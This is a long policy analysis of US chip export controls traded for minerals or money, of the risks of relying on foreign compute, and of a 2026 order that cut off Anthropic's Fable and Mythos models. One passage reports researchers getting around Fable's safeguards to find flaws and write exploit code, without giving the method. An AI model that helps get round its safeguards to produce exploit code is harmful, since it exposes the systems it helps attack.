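A company or country that loses its supply and has no ready substitute has to ask what the supplier wants in return for restoring it. The United States has given a security reason for most of its restrictions on chips and chipmaking tools since 2018, but it has eased several of them in return for minerals or money. A demand is tied to the security reason if meeting it would reduce the danger officials cited. For example, placing inspectors inside a company that broke export law could reduce that danger, but a promise to buy soybeans could not.

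### ZTE's ban and reprieve

In April 2018 the Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying ZTE, China's second-largest maker of telecoms equipment, for seven years. ZTE had settled charges in 2017 over trade with Iran and North Korea. The department found that ZTE had then lied about disciplining the employees involved, who had received their full bonuses. The ban covered even off-the-shelf components and threatened to put ZTE out of business, according to a law firm's alert, *ZTE Export Privileges to Be Reinstated Under Terms of New Settlement Agreement* (2018).

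On 13 May President Trump tweeted that he and President Xi were working to get ZTE back into business, because China was losing too many jobs. The next day he linked the rescue to a "larger trade deal" (Axios, 2018). A person familiar with the matter told the Los Angeles Times (2018) that China would ease its tariffs on American farm goods in exchange.

In the June settlement, ZTE agreed to pay $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow, replace its whole management team and accept compliance specialists inside the company for ten years. The settlement contained nothing about farming. Commerce lifted the ban in July, after ZTE deposited the escrow money. Wilbur Ross, then Commerce Secretary, said on CNBC, "We still retain the power to shut them down again," according to Fortune's *China's ZTE to Pay $1.4 Billion U.S. Fine* (2018).

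The written terms fitted the offence, but Trump offered them for an unrelated reason, and he did not get the trade deal he wanted. New American tariffs on Chinese goods took effect on 6 July, and China answered the same day with tariffs on American soybeans.

### Huawei, threatened and never reprieved

BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, citing alleged breaches of American sanctions on Iran. Within days, Trump suggested that a trade deal might include Huawei. After meeting Xi in Osaka in June, he said American companies could resume some sales to Huawei. The trade agreement the United States and China signed in January 2020 did not cover the company.

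Huawei could still order chips from Taiwan, so in 2020 BIS used the foreign direct product rule to stop foreign foundries from supplying it. TSMC ended its shipments that September, and Huawei's revenue fell by almost 30% in 2021. US officials kept licensing some less advanced parts, but they never granted Huawei a general reprieve in return for a Chinese concession. In practice, the restriction therefore remained a security measure, although Trump had said he might trade it.

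### Machines from the Netherlands and Japan

Washington wanted its allies to refuse the same Chinese customers. In 2019 ASML was about to make its first sale of an extreme ultraviolet machine to China. The machine contained too little American technology for Washington to block the sale under the rules of the time. According to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an article in the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, Mike Pompeo, then Secretary of State, raised the sale with the Dutch prime minister, and the Dutch saw an American intelligence assessment. The export licence lapsed and ASML never shipped the machine.

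Chinese chipmakers turned to deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older type. In 2023 the Netherlands restricted exports of the most advanced DUV machines, and Japan began requiring export licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment. In September 2024 the Dutch also took over the licensing of two older ASML models that BIS had begun to control. In return, Washington's new foreign direct product rules that December exempted equipment shipped from countries with comparable controls, including the Netherlands and Japan.

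The demand matched the security reason, but the years of negotiation gave Chinese companies time to stock up. China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024. Chinese factories have at least 340 DUV machines, over twice as many as in late 2023, according to one estimate in the Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*.

Those machines need regular maintenance. The United States bars American toolmakers from servicing equipment in China's advanced chip factories, but the Netherlands and Japan still let ASML and Tokyo Electron do so, as ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains. The Match Act, now attached to a defence bill that Congress has not passed, would give the US government some control over that work.

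Under the Senate's version of the Match Act, allies would have 150 days to adopt matching controls, and the administration could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days. If officials then certified that an ally had not complied and that diplomacy had failed, the Commerce Department would have to impose the controls itself. The House version would not let the administration accept allied rules that are weaker in practice. Rob Jetten, the Dutch prime minister, plans to raise the bill with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, and the European Union has also objected.

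Dutch critics point out that Washington pressed ASML to give up sales for security reasons while letting Nvidia sell advanced chips to China in exchange for a quarter of the proceeds. Up to $9 billion of ASML's Chinese sales are at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). A lithography machine can make chips for decades, which is a security reason to control it more strictly than a chip. But it is hard for Washington to ask an ally to bear that cost while it takes a share of chip sales that carry a related risk.

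China is also pressing these companies. Under decrees it adopted this year, foreign companies that break contracts to comply with another country's sanctions could face heavy penalties. ASML could therefore violate Chinese rules if it obeyed a US order to stop servicing a Chinese customer's machines.

### Design software for rare earths

Trump announced steep tariffs on 2 April 2025. Two days later China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Carmakers in the United States and Europe had to shut some plants temporarily, according to the Canadian Mining Journal's *Trump leaves Beijing with no rare earth deal confirmed*. The two governments agreed in Geneva in May to cut tariffs, but American officials soon accused China of holding back the minerals.

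In late May BIS told the three main vendors of chip-design software, Synopsys, Cadence and Germany's Siemens, that they needed licences to sell to China. Synopsys earned about 16% of its revenue there and Cadence about 12%. In the same weeks BIS restricted exports of ethane, a gas used mostly to make plastics, on the grounds that China's military might use it.

After another round of talks in London, China agreed to speed up its mineral licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in June that the United States would remove its "countermeasures" once the rare earths arrived. At the start of July, BIS withdrew the software requirement, less than six weeks after imposing it, although nobody had shown that Chinese companies would now use the software more safely.

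The stop was therefore unrelated to any danger from the software, though it quickly helped to free minerals that matter for American security, because missiles and fighter aircraft need rare-earth magnets. Less than two weeks after the reversal, China's competition regulator approved Synopsys's $35 billion purchase of the American software company Ansys. The timing doesn't prove a link, but Beijing can withhold merger approvals as well as minerals.

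### A price for the H20 and the H200

The Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and announced in July that it would allow them again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the chip had been part of the agreement with China over magnets. In August, Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. This arrangement raised legal problems because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids charging a fee for considering a licence application.

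Trump raised the government's share to 25% when he announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell China the much faster H200. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions in BIS's January 2026 rule. Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity sold to US customers, exports could not reduce the supply available to Americans, and buyers had to screen their own customers. An independent laboratory in the United States also had to test the chips. Because TSMC makes them in Taiwan, this brought them into the United States, where they faced a 25% import tariff, which avoids the constitutional ban on taxing exports.

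The screening and testing served a security purpose, and the cap at least limited how much computing power China could gain. The tariff and the earlier revenue share served no security purpose.

Washington got little for allowing H200 sales to China. Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Close Beijing Summit* (2026) reported that none of the ten approved buyers had received an H200 by mid-May 2026. Nvidia later sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related products to China in the three months to 25 October. If the tariff applied to the full price of all those sales, the government collected about $600 million, compared with Nvidia's profit of $65.3 billion for the same quarter.

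About 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were still in Hong Kong because Beijing had not yet allowed them into the mainland. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them, without giving a reason. How much a government can gain by offering chips depends on what the buyer's government would give up to get them, and Beijing preferred that its companies buy from Huawei.

### The affiliates rule and the truce at Busan

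For years a company on the Entity List could avoid the restrictions by buying through an unlisted subsidiary. The affiliates rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025, closed this loophole by extending the restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by listed companies. The National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* gives the example of two listed owners with stakes of 30% and 20%, which are added together and so meet the threshold.

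On 9 October China announced much broader controls on rare earths. Foreign companies would need Beijing's permission to export many products, even ones made outside China, if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. The United States restricts foreign-made chips in much the same way.

China had also just stopped exports from the Chinese plants of Nexperia, a Dutch company with a Chinese owner, after the Dutch government took control of the company's main decisions. Nexperia makes simple, cheap chips, but cars need hundreds of them, and several manufacturers had to cut production. A country can therefore use its place in the supply chain against others even if it does not lead in AI chips.

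Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists the terms. China would suspend its October controls, issue general licences for rare earths and other minerals, end its investigations of American chip companies and let Nexperia's exports resume. It would also buy 25 million tonnes of American soybeans a year until 2028. The United States would lower some tariffs and suspend the affiliates rule for a year.

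*United States and China Negotiate One Year Trade Deal*, by lawyers at Wiley Rein, describes the suspension of the BIS rule as a concession made in return for China's delay of its October controls. BIS had presented the rule as a way to stop evasion, and pausing it reopened the loophole. China's delay eased a different danger, that US industries and armed forces would lose minerals they needed.

The Affiliates Rule was due to take effect again on 10 November 2026, but BIS extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. It gave no substantive reason, though the new date matches the end of the trade truce, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). Congress may take part of the decision away from BIS. The version of the Match Act introduced in April would restrict chipmaking tools for five named Chinese companies and all their subsidiaries,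 including any created later, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*.

China kept more of its leverage than the White House had suggested. The 2025 fact sheet described the general licences as the "de facto removal" of controls imposed since 2023. But China continued to require the licences for seven rare earths that it had introduced in April 2025, and in May 2026 its exports of yttrium, dysprosium and terbium were still about half their earlier level. After the Beijing summit that month, the White House (2026) said only that China would "address" American concerns about shortages.

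### From Washington to Shenzhen

The two presidents met again in Washington in late September 2026. They agreed to lower tariffs on $30 billion of non-sensitive goods in each direction and to hold talks about AI risks. The Tribune's *US, China agree on favourable tariff for $30 bn non-sensitive goods*, citing the American fact sheet, reports that they promised only to keep working on rare earth shortages.

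Days before Trump and Xi next met, in Shenzhen on 19 November, BIS published its rule on remote access to chips. China's Commerce Ministry said the rule violated the leaders' agreement and threatened countermeasures. Xi still greeted Trump at the airport, breaking with nearly five decades of precedent. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told Bloomberg that Beijing attributed the new controls to divisions within the US administration and had reason to stay close to Trump (*Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, The Straits Times). The summit produced no major breakthrough.

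Beijing extended the suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January, a week before the ban was due to return. China makes 99% of the world's primary gallium, according to American government estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce*, so waiting did not reduce its ability to cause harm. Short extensions let a government maintain a threat without carrying it out, and both governments now use them. On 25 November, six weeks before the truce expires, Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on China, according to Voice of America.

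The remote-access rule is an exception to the pattern of 2025. The administration imposed it during a truce, when a government bargaining only for commercial gain would have held it back, and so far has not offered to withdraw it.

### What other countries have had to promise

Gulf access to chips first depended on limiting ties with China. American officials worried that G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, would pass technology to its Chinese partners. G42 sold its Chinese holdings and agreed to remove Huawei equipment. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board. The two companies also gave the American and Emirati governments binding security assurances. Microsoft later received licences to install advanced chips in the Emirates. This was close to the exchange of access for security that Heim and others recommend.

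The Trump administration kept the security terms but added economic ones. Under the May 2025 agreement to supply the Emirates with up to 500,000 chips a year, the Emirates would align its national security rules with American ones and prevent diversion. It would also build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those at home, an economic term that does not protect the chips in the Emirates from diversion. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each, subject to security and reporting requirements.

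Washington used trade to obtain security cooperation from Malaysia and Cambodia. The agreements that both countries signed in October 2025 require them to align with American export controls and to keep their companies from supplying goods that those controls restrict. In return, the United States held its general tariff on their goods at 19% and exempted some products. The tariff it had threatened applied to furniture and clothing as much as to electronics.

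Malaysia's promise to follow American export controls did not secure its supply of chips. Thirteen months later, BIS made it one of the five countries that need a licence for every advanced AI chip. Smuggling through Malaysia gave BIS a reason to do so, and the trade agreement had not guaranteed chips. Still, a government deciding whether to sign a similar agreement will notice that it would have to follow future American controls without being protected from them.

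### Whether controls are worth bargaining with

| Episode | What Washington sought or accepted | Tied to the stated security reason? |
|---|---|---|
| ZTE, 2018 | Penalties and monitors; a hoped-for trade deal | Settlement yes, trade deal no |
| Huawei, 2019–20 | A possible part in trade talks | Restriction yes, offer no |
| Dutch and Japanese tools | Matching controls | Yes |
| Design software, 2025 | Rare-earth shipments | No |
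| H20, 2025 | Magnets, then 15% of revenue | No |
| H200, 2026 | Testing, buyer checks and a cap; a 25% tariff | Checks and cap yes, tariff no |
| Affiliates rule, 2025–26 | Suspension of Chinese mineral controls | No |
| Gulf chips, 2024–26 | Security safeguards; investment in America | Safeguards yes, investment no |
| Malaysia and Cambodia, 2025 | Alignment with American controls | Yes |

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) criticises the Biden and Trump administrations for treating advanced chips as a prize to restrict or trade. It argues mainly that smugglers get round the controls, that developers find ways to do more with less computing power, and that countries gain from using AI widely as well as from building the best models. It also says Washington's policy changes make it hard for the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan to plan their own industries.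 It recommends adding controls, agreed with allies, on cloud access and the use of models.

But if chips are losing their value as a chokepoint, that could be a reason to bargain with them soon. People who favour bargaining argue that leverage has no value unless a government is willing to use it. The newsletter Amuse on X makes this case against the Match Act. It cites the Dutch decision on ASML's machine and the affiliates rule as evidence of what a president can obtain when he is free to tighten or relax a control. A foreign government has little reason to offer anything for a restriction that nobody can lift.

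The record gives this argument some support. Suspending the affiliates rule helped stop Chinese controls that could have closed factories around the world, and Washington had no quick substitute for the minerals. But the exchange also rewarded China for threatening those controls. Once Beijing knows that a shortage of magnets can loosen chip controls, it has reason to keep its licensing system and to create new threats before each deadline. The ASML case supports the argument less, because Washington asked the Dutch to share a security policy and did not offer to trade it for concessions.

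Congress is moving towards fixed rules on chip exports. The AI Overwatch Act would let it block chip licences for countries such as China, much as it can block arms sales. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* describes the pending bills as ending the president's freedom to trade controls away. Losing that freedom would make the security case for the controls more believable to allies that lose sales by following them. China would keep its hold over minerals, so a president who could no longer offer chips would have to offer tariff cuts or something else Beijing wants in exchange for minerals.

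## Whether importing chips makes a country less dependent

A government that obtains American chips can keep using them even if the United States later refuses to sell it more, which makes it more independent than a government that rents computing power from abroad. But an AI service needs much more than chips, and American companies supply much of the rest. The harm from a cut-off would depend on which part stops and how long the buyer can manage without it.

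### What a data centre needs after the chips arrive

Suppose a public hospital network in Brazil uses AI to read scans. It could send the scans to a model on an American developer's servers, rent space in a data centre that an American company runs in São Paulo, or buy its own chips and download a model. The table lists what each option relies on, with rough estimates of how soon an interruption would affect the hospitals.

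| What the hospitals rely on | Who can stop it | How soon it would hurt | Main legal route |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model on the developer's servers | The developer or its government | Hours | Export-licence order or sanctions |
| A data centre run by a foreign company | The operator or its home government | Hours or days | Sanctions, an export order or the contract |
| Software updates | The chip designer or the US government | Weeks or months, as security flaws build up | Sanctions or export controls |
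| Repairs and spare parts | The supplier or the US government | Months or years, as parts fail | Sanctions or export controls |
| Replacement chips | The US government, or a seller with too few chips | Years, as the old chips age | Licence requirement for advanced chips |
| A downloaded open-weight model | Nobody, for the copy already held | Only when the hospitals need a newer version | Controls on later releases |

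Chavez (2026), in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, explains the two main legal routes. The Treasury can use sanctions to make it illegal for American firms to deal with a named person or organisation. The Commerce Department can use export controls to single out customers by nationality, as well as by destination or use.

The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a company within a day. Its export-control bureau, BIS, does this by sending an "is-informed" letter, which takes effect when it arrives. BIS has sent these letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and it does not publish them, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee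 in July 2026 that the letters don't need their formal sign-off (S&P Global (2026)).

Stopping updates or repairs would cause damage gradually. Installed software would keep running, but newly discovered security flaws would go unfixed, and newer models might not run on that software. The US government has sometimes allowed maintenance, for example by licensing sales that kept existing Huawei networks running. Chavez points out that it did so at its own discretion, without a clear rule.

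A supplier can also limit service without an order from Washington, as SpaceX did when it restricted Ukraine's use of Starlink satellite internet. Owning chips doesn't leave a buyer free to use them as it likes. Since November 2026, an operator may need an American licence to serve Chinese companies with chips it already has, as Kasanmascheff notes in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*.

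### Who runs the data centres

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examines which companies ran 775 data-centre projects outside the United States. Most estimates of a country's computing power count the computing hardware inside its borders, whoever runs it. The operator matters because states claim authority over their own companies' conduct abroad. In 2024 the researchers used an AI search tool to look for projects in each of 193 countries, checked the sources by hand, and found projects in 123 of them. The projects, some of them only planned, represented $360 billion of investment.

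| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|
| American company | 18% | 48% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% |
| Other domestic operator | 10% | 11% |
| Other foreign operator | 12% | close to 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% |

American companies ran fewer than one in five of the projects, but those projects made up almost half of the total value. Among projects with reported AI uses, they ran 27%, which made up 56% of the value. In 26 countries, American companies were the only operators that the researchers could link to any investment. The same was true of Chinese companies in eight countries, including Ghana and Zambia.

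The unidentified operators are the largest source of uncertainty. The American share of investment would be 48% if none of them were American and 84% if all of them were. The true figure is probably closer to 48%, because a company like Amazon is easier to identify than a small local firm.

The study has other limits. It treats investment as a stand-in for computing power, although the same money buys less where construction or imported equipment costs more. It relies on public reports, and some governments, especially China's, deliberately say little about their computing projects. Its data end in the third quarter of 2024, before the largest Gulf deals. Still, a government that counts every data centre on its territory as its own will probably overestimate how much computing power it controls.

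### What the operator's government can demand

An American company that runs a data centre in São Paulo has to obey both Brazilian and American law. Chavez distinguishes two powers this gives Washington, a "kill switch" to cut off a service and a "long arm" to obtain data. They correspond to Farrell and Newman's chokepoint and panopticon effects.

The International Criminal Court has been subject to the first of these powers. After the United States sanctioned its prosecutor, Karim Khan, he reportedly lost access to his Microsoft email. Microsoft told the British Parliament that the court had decided to disconnect him, but later corrected that testimony after reports that the company had warned the court to cut Khan off or lose all service.

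The CLOUD Act lets American authorities require a provider to hand over data it holds abroad. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets them require secret help with surveillance of foreigners overseas. In its report for the second half of 2025, Microsoft disclosed that it had handed over content belonging to a European business customer.

Richardson and colleagues caution that a legal claim over a data centre does not guarantee control of it, because control also depends on enforcement and the company's cooperation. For example, Brazil could send police to keep a site open, but the police could not supply passwords or updates held at the company's head office.

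### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

The US government's broadest cut-off of its allies so far involved AI models. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of organisations could use it to defend against cyberattacks.

On 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, which threatened civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic had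 no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut down both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that less capable models could find the same flaws and that every model the company tested could produce the same code. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a very different account from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, who said the technique made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. According to Anthropic, government testers later agreed that its old and new safeguards were extraordinarily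 strong. If so, the danger was probably smaller than Sacks suggested.

On 26 June Lutnick partly lifted the restriction on Mythos, while Fable stayed offline. His letter exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff (quoted in Reddie, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, 2026). About 100 American organisations regained access to Mythos, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

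Commerce withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable worldwide the next day. It had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also stopped more harmless requests. Anthropic was still working with the government to restore foreign partners' access to Mythos. In exchange for the order being lifted, the company agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future model releases, according to Mint's *‘We'll begin restoring access tomorrow’*. These security terms went well beyond the reported flaw.

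OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, without an order, and gave access first to a small group of vetted partners, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

### Whether the order was lawful

In an analysis on Mondaq, the law firm Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in Lutnick's letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The firm says no one had used these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide.

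Rozenshtein thinks the order had a plausible legal basis, depending on what it controlled. Export law fits a model's parameters best, but Fable's parameters never left Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would have mainly affected the company's foreign employees. Dangerous output, such as code for an attack, might also count as controlled technology, but that would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters were inadequate. Ordinary remote use is the hardest to treat as an export, for much the same reasons that rented compute is hard to treat as one.

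Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, invoking the major questions doctrine. This doctrine requires an agency to have clear permission from Congress to make decisions of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court had relied heavily on it in February when it struck down the administration's emergency tariffs (Rasser 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). Commerce lifted the order a week after Legion sued.

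A foreign customer has little protection even when the legal grounds for a cut-off are weak, because the cut-off takes effect at once and a lawsuit usually takes months. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has tools to limit a model's spread if they do not follow the administration's voluntary review process.

### How allies reacted

Allies got no special treatment. NATO was among the bodies that lost access, and the White House told Britain there was "zero chance" of an exemption, according to The Next Web (2026). The European Commission said such measures should not discriminate against partners (Reuters, *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*, 2026).

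Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that countries would be wrong not to diversify. "It is never a good idea to have one option," he said (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) calls for more European research on leading models and enough computing power to develop them.

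Several of these governments also tried to regain access to the American models. At the Group of Seven summit in France a few days after the order, leaders discussed a plan to give selected "trusted partners" access, according to Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). French President Emmanuel Macron raised the matter directly with the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI. Building a European alternative would take years, so these governments had little choice in the short term but to ask for access.

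James Lewis, a technology specialist at CEPA, an American think tank, expects the order to send European and Asian customers to Chinese open-weight models, which no government can suddenly switch off. He gives no figures for customers lost. An 18-day interruption may be too short to make many companies change models, but it gives them a reason to keep a second one ready.

### What the shutdown implies for chips

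Fable stopped within hours because it ran on servers under Anthropic's control. A Brazilian data centre that could no longer buy chips could still use its old ones to run any model it had stored. The June order therefore does not show that Washington can turn off hardware already sold, but it does show that Washington will cut off close allies without warning. Washington used the same kind of letter that BIS uses for chips, and it would have a firmer legal basis for stopping chip shipments, which the law plainly covers.

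A refusal to sell chips might last longer than the June order did. That order also hurt American customers, and a long ban could have reduced confidence in the whole American AI industry, so both sides wanted a quick settlement. Refusing to sell chips to Brazil would not hurt American users, and Nvidia could sell the chips to someone else while they are scarce.

### A stock of chips without new deliveries

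An export ban stops new deliveries but doesn't remove the chips a country already has. Suppose a country has 10,000 chips and can buy no more, while the leading developer has a million of the same type and triples its computing power every year. The country's computing power would fall from 1% of the leader's to about 0.33% after one year.

| Years after the cut-off | Leader's computing power, in chips of the original type | Country's chips | Country as a share of the leader |
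|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 | 3 million | 10,000 | 0.33% |
| 2 | 9 million | 10,000 | 0.11% |
| 3 | 27 million | 10,000 | 0.037% |

After three years, the country's stock is 1/27 of its original size relative to the leader's. If the leader's stock grows by a factor of g each year, the fraction left after t years is 1/gᵗ. If the leader's stock doubled every year, the fraction would be 1/8 after three years. If 5% of the country's chips also failed each year and it had no spares, 1/27 would become about 1/31.

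However, the chips do not get slower. A scan that takes one second to read today will still take one second in three years, and a better model may read it more accurately if the hospitals can still obtain one that runs on their machines. A frozen stock is therefore good enough for work whose demands stay about the same, but nearly useless for competing with leading developers. It may also become inadequate for defending a network, because attackers will use newer models on newer chips.

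Owning chips also gives a country time to find another supplier. If chips last five years, they would cover a wait as long as Japan's two years for a new rare-earth supplier, but not the six years Europe needed to build Ariane. A hospital that relies on a model on someone else's servers may have only hours to find a replacement if it loses access.

### Local operators and open models

If a local company runs the data centre instead of an American company, the US government has no American operator to give orders to, and American authorities have a harder time obtaining the data. But Chavez observes that even a European-owned service may run on American chips, software, models and updates, all of which the US government can still restrict.

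American cloud companies offer partial protection against a cut-off. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud is managed separately and staffed by EU residents. Microsoft has promised to keep a copy of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if it had to stop service. Google sells a version of its cloud that can run without any outside connection. A sanctions order would override any promise to keep these services going, but the arrangements could slow a cut-off and give customers time to move.

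Encryption gives better protection against demands for data. If only the customer holds the key, a cloud company that receives an American order can hand over only scrambled files. The protection is weaker while a service is processing the data, because the service usually has to unscramble the data first.

The June order would not have affected a hospital running a downloaded open-weight model on its own chips. The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the American leaders, which probably matters less for reading scans than for defending a network. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend using these models as a hedge, alongside negotiated access to American models, local capacity to run models and better basic security. They warn that the hedge is more exposed to politics than people usually assume.

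Owned chips and open models are much more useful together, because an AI service needs both. A country that owns chips, has downloaded a model, and has people who can maintain them can keep an existing service running for years without anyone's permission.

### Promises of access and a European law

A contract can require a company to give notice, pay compensation or help a customer move, but it cannot bind the US government. A promise from Washington is therefore worth more. American officials have called their assurance of continued chip supplies to the United Arab Emirates "ironclad", as long as the Emirates keeps to its security terms. The assurance is not a law, so a later administration could drop it, though that would somewhat damage its reputation.

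Chavez wants the US government to accept published limits on cutting off trusted partners. It would need a specific reason to do so, such as diversion of chips or a serious security breach. It would normally give notice and a chance to fix the problem, choose the narrowest restriction that worked, and keep hospitals and other essential services running. These terms could start in deals under the American AI Exports Program and later become law.

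Rasser proposes an independent agency to check whether a reported danger is real. It would have 72 hours for an emergency review and 30 days to issue a written decision. A narrow flaw might require only a patch and monitoring. This process might have spared Fable's users an 18-day shutdown, since a new filter was enough to satisfy the government. Foreign buyers would still have to trust Congress not to change the law.

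GPS offers an example of a more durable promise. The United States stopped degrading the civilian signal in 2000, and in 2007 it committed to building future satellites without the ability to do so. A president can reverse a mere policy overnight, whereas the missing equipment can't be added to a satellite already in orbit.

The European Union is trying to rely less on American promises. Its proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would sort cloud and AI services into four levels of assurance. The lowest requires infrastructure located in the EU, and the highest requires control of the whole supply chain, free of interference from outside the bloc. Public bodies would have to use higher levels for more sensitive work, and some would have to replace foreign services. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, wants to ensure that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems.

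The law could do a lot about operators and data but very little about chips. Read literally, its highest level would probably exclude any data centre that runs on Nvidia processors. Chavez fears that Europe will spend years and billions of euros for an uncertain return, and thinks that only Washington can limit its own power. But European governments can pass their own law without waiting for Washington. The draft also lets the Commission certify some non-European providers, which gives Washington a reason to offer the limits Chavez wants.

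### Checking where chips are

Washington restricts sales to some friendly countries because it fears the chips will end up in China. If a seller could show that its chips had stayed where they were supposed to be, BIS would have less reason to refuse a licence. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes one popular method, in which a server at a known location sends a signal to a chip and the chip sends back a reply that proves its identity.

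The time a chip takes to answer a server limits how far away the chip can be. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within ten milliseconds of the request must come from a chip no more than 1,000 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip smuggled to Shenzhen would need at least 25 milliseconds to answer a server in Kuala Lumpur over fibre. A smuggler can delay the reply, making the chip seem farther away, but cannot make the reply arrive sooner.

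The Chip Security Act, one of the three chip bills in the pending annual defence bill, would make location checks compulsory. As introduced in May 2025, it gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require these checks on advanced chips before export (TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026, and Eastland reported on 4 December that congressional leaders could release the defence bill's final text within days. As of November, the administration had not endorsed the chip measures, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

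The bill may require less than its supporters suggest. The draft would accept inspections or a company's own statement instead of signals from the chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). A false statement is much easier to produce than a fake signal. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* adds that the draft does not say what should happen if someone breaks into the secure part of a chip or fakes its signals.

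The chip industry's public doubts about feasibility may be overstated. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet the requirements. Nvidia did not comment, but its decision to make some foreign cloud companies install tracking software supports his account. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software, Fleet Intelligence, already covers more than 100,000 processors.

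These location checks could help a buyer in Malaysia get more chips, but an American company, and through it the US government, would also learn where the chips are. Nvidia has not said what it will do to customers that refuse the checks. It could withhold updates or future deliveries, so even software that only reports a chip's location could help the US government enforce other demands.

### The dispute over remote shut-off

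Before the bill appeared, Foster told Reuters that he wanted to check where chips were and to stop them from starting up without a proper export licence. The bill leaves out the licence requirement and postpones other intrusive measures, such as slowing a chip down, until officials have studied whether they would work.

Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips had no backdoors for remote access or control. It also opposed adding one, arguing that "there is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor" (Taipei Times (2025)). A hidden shut-off would be a serious security risk, because a hostile government or criminal who found it could disable chips used by hospitals and power companies as well as those held by smugglers. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said at the time that officials were discussing software or hardware changes, but the only one he mentioned was better location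 tracking.

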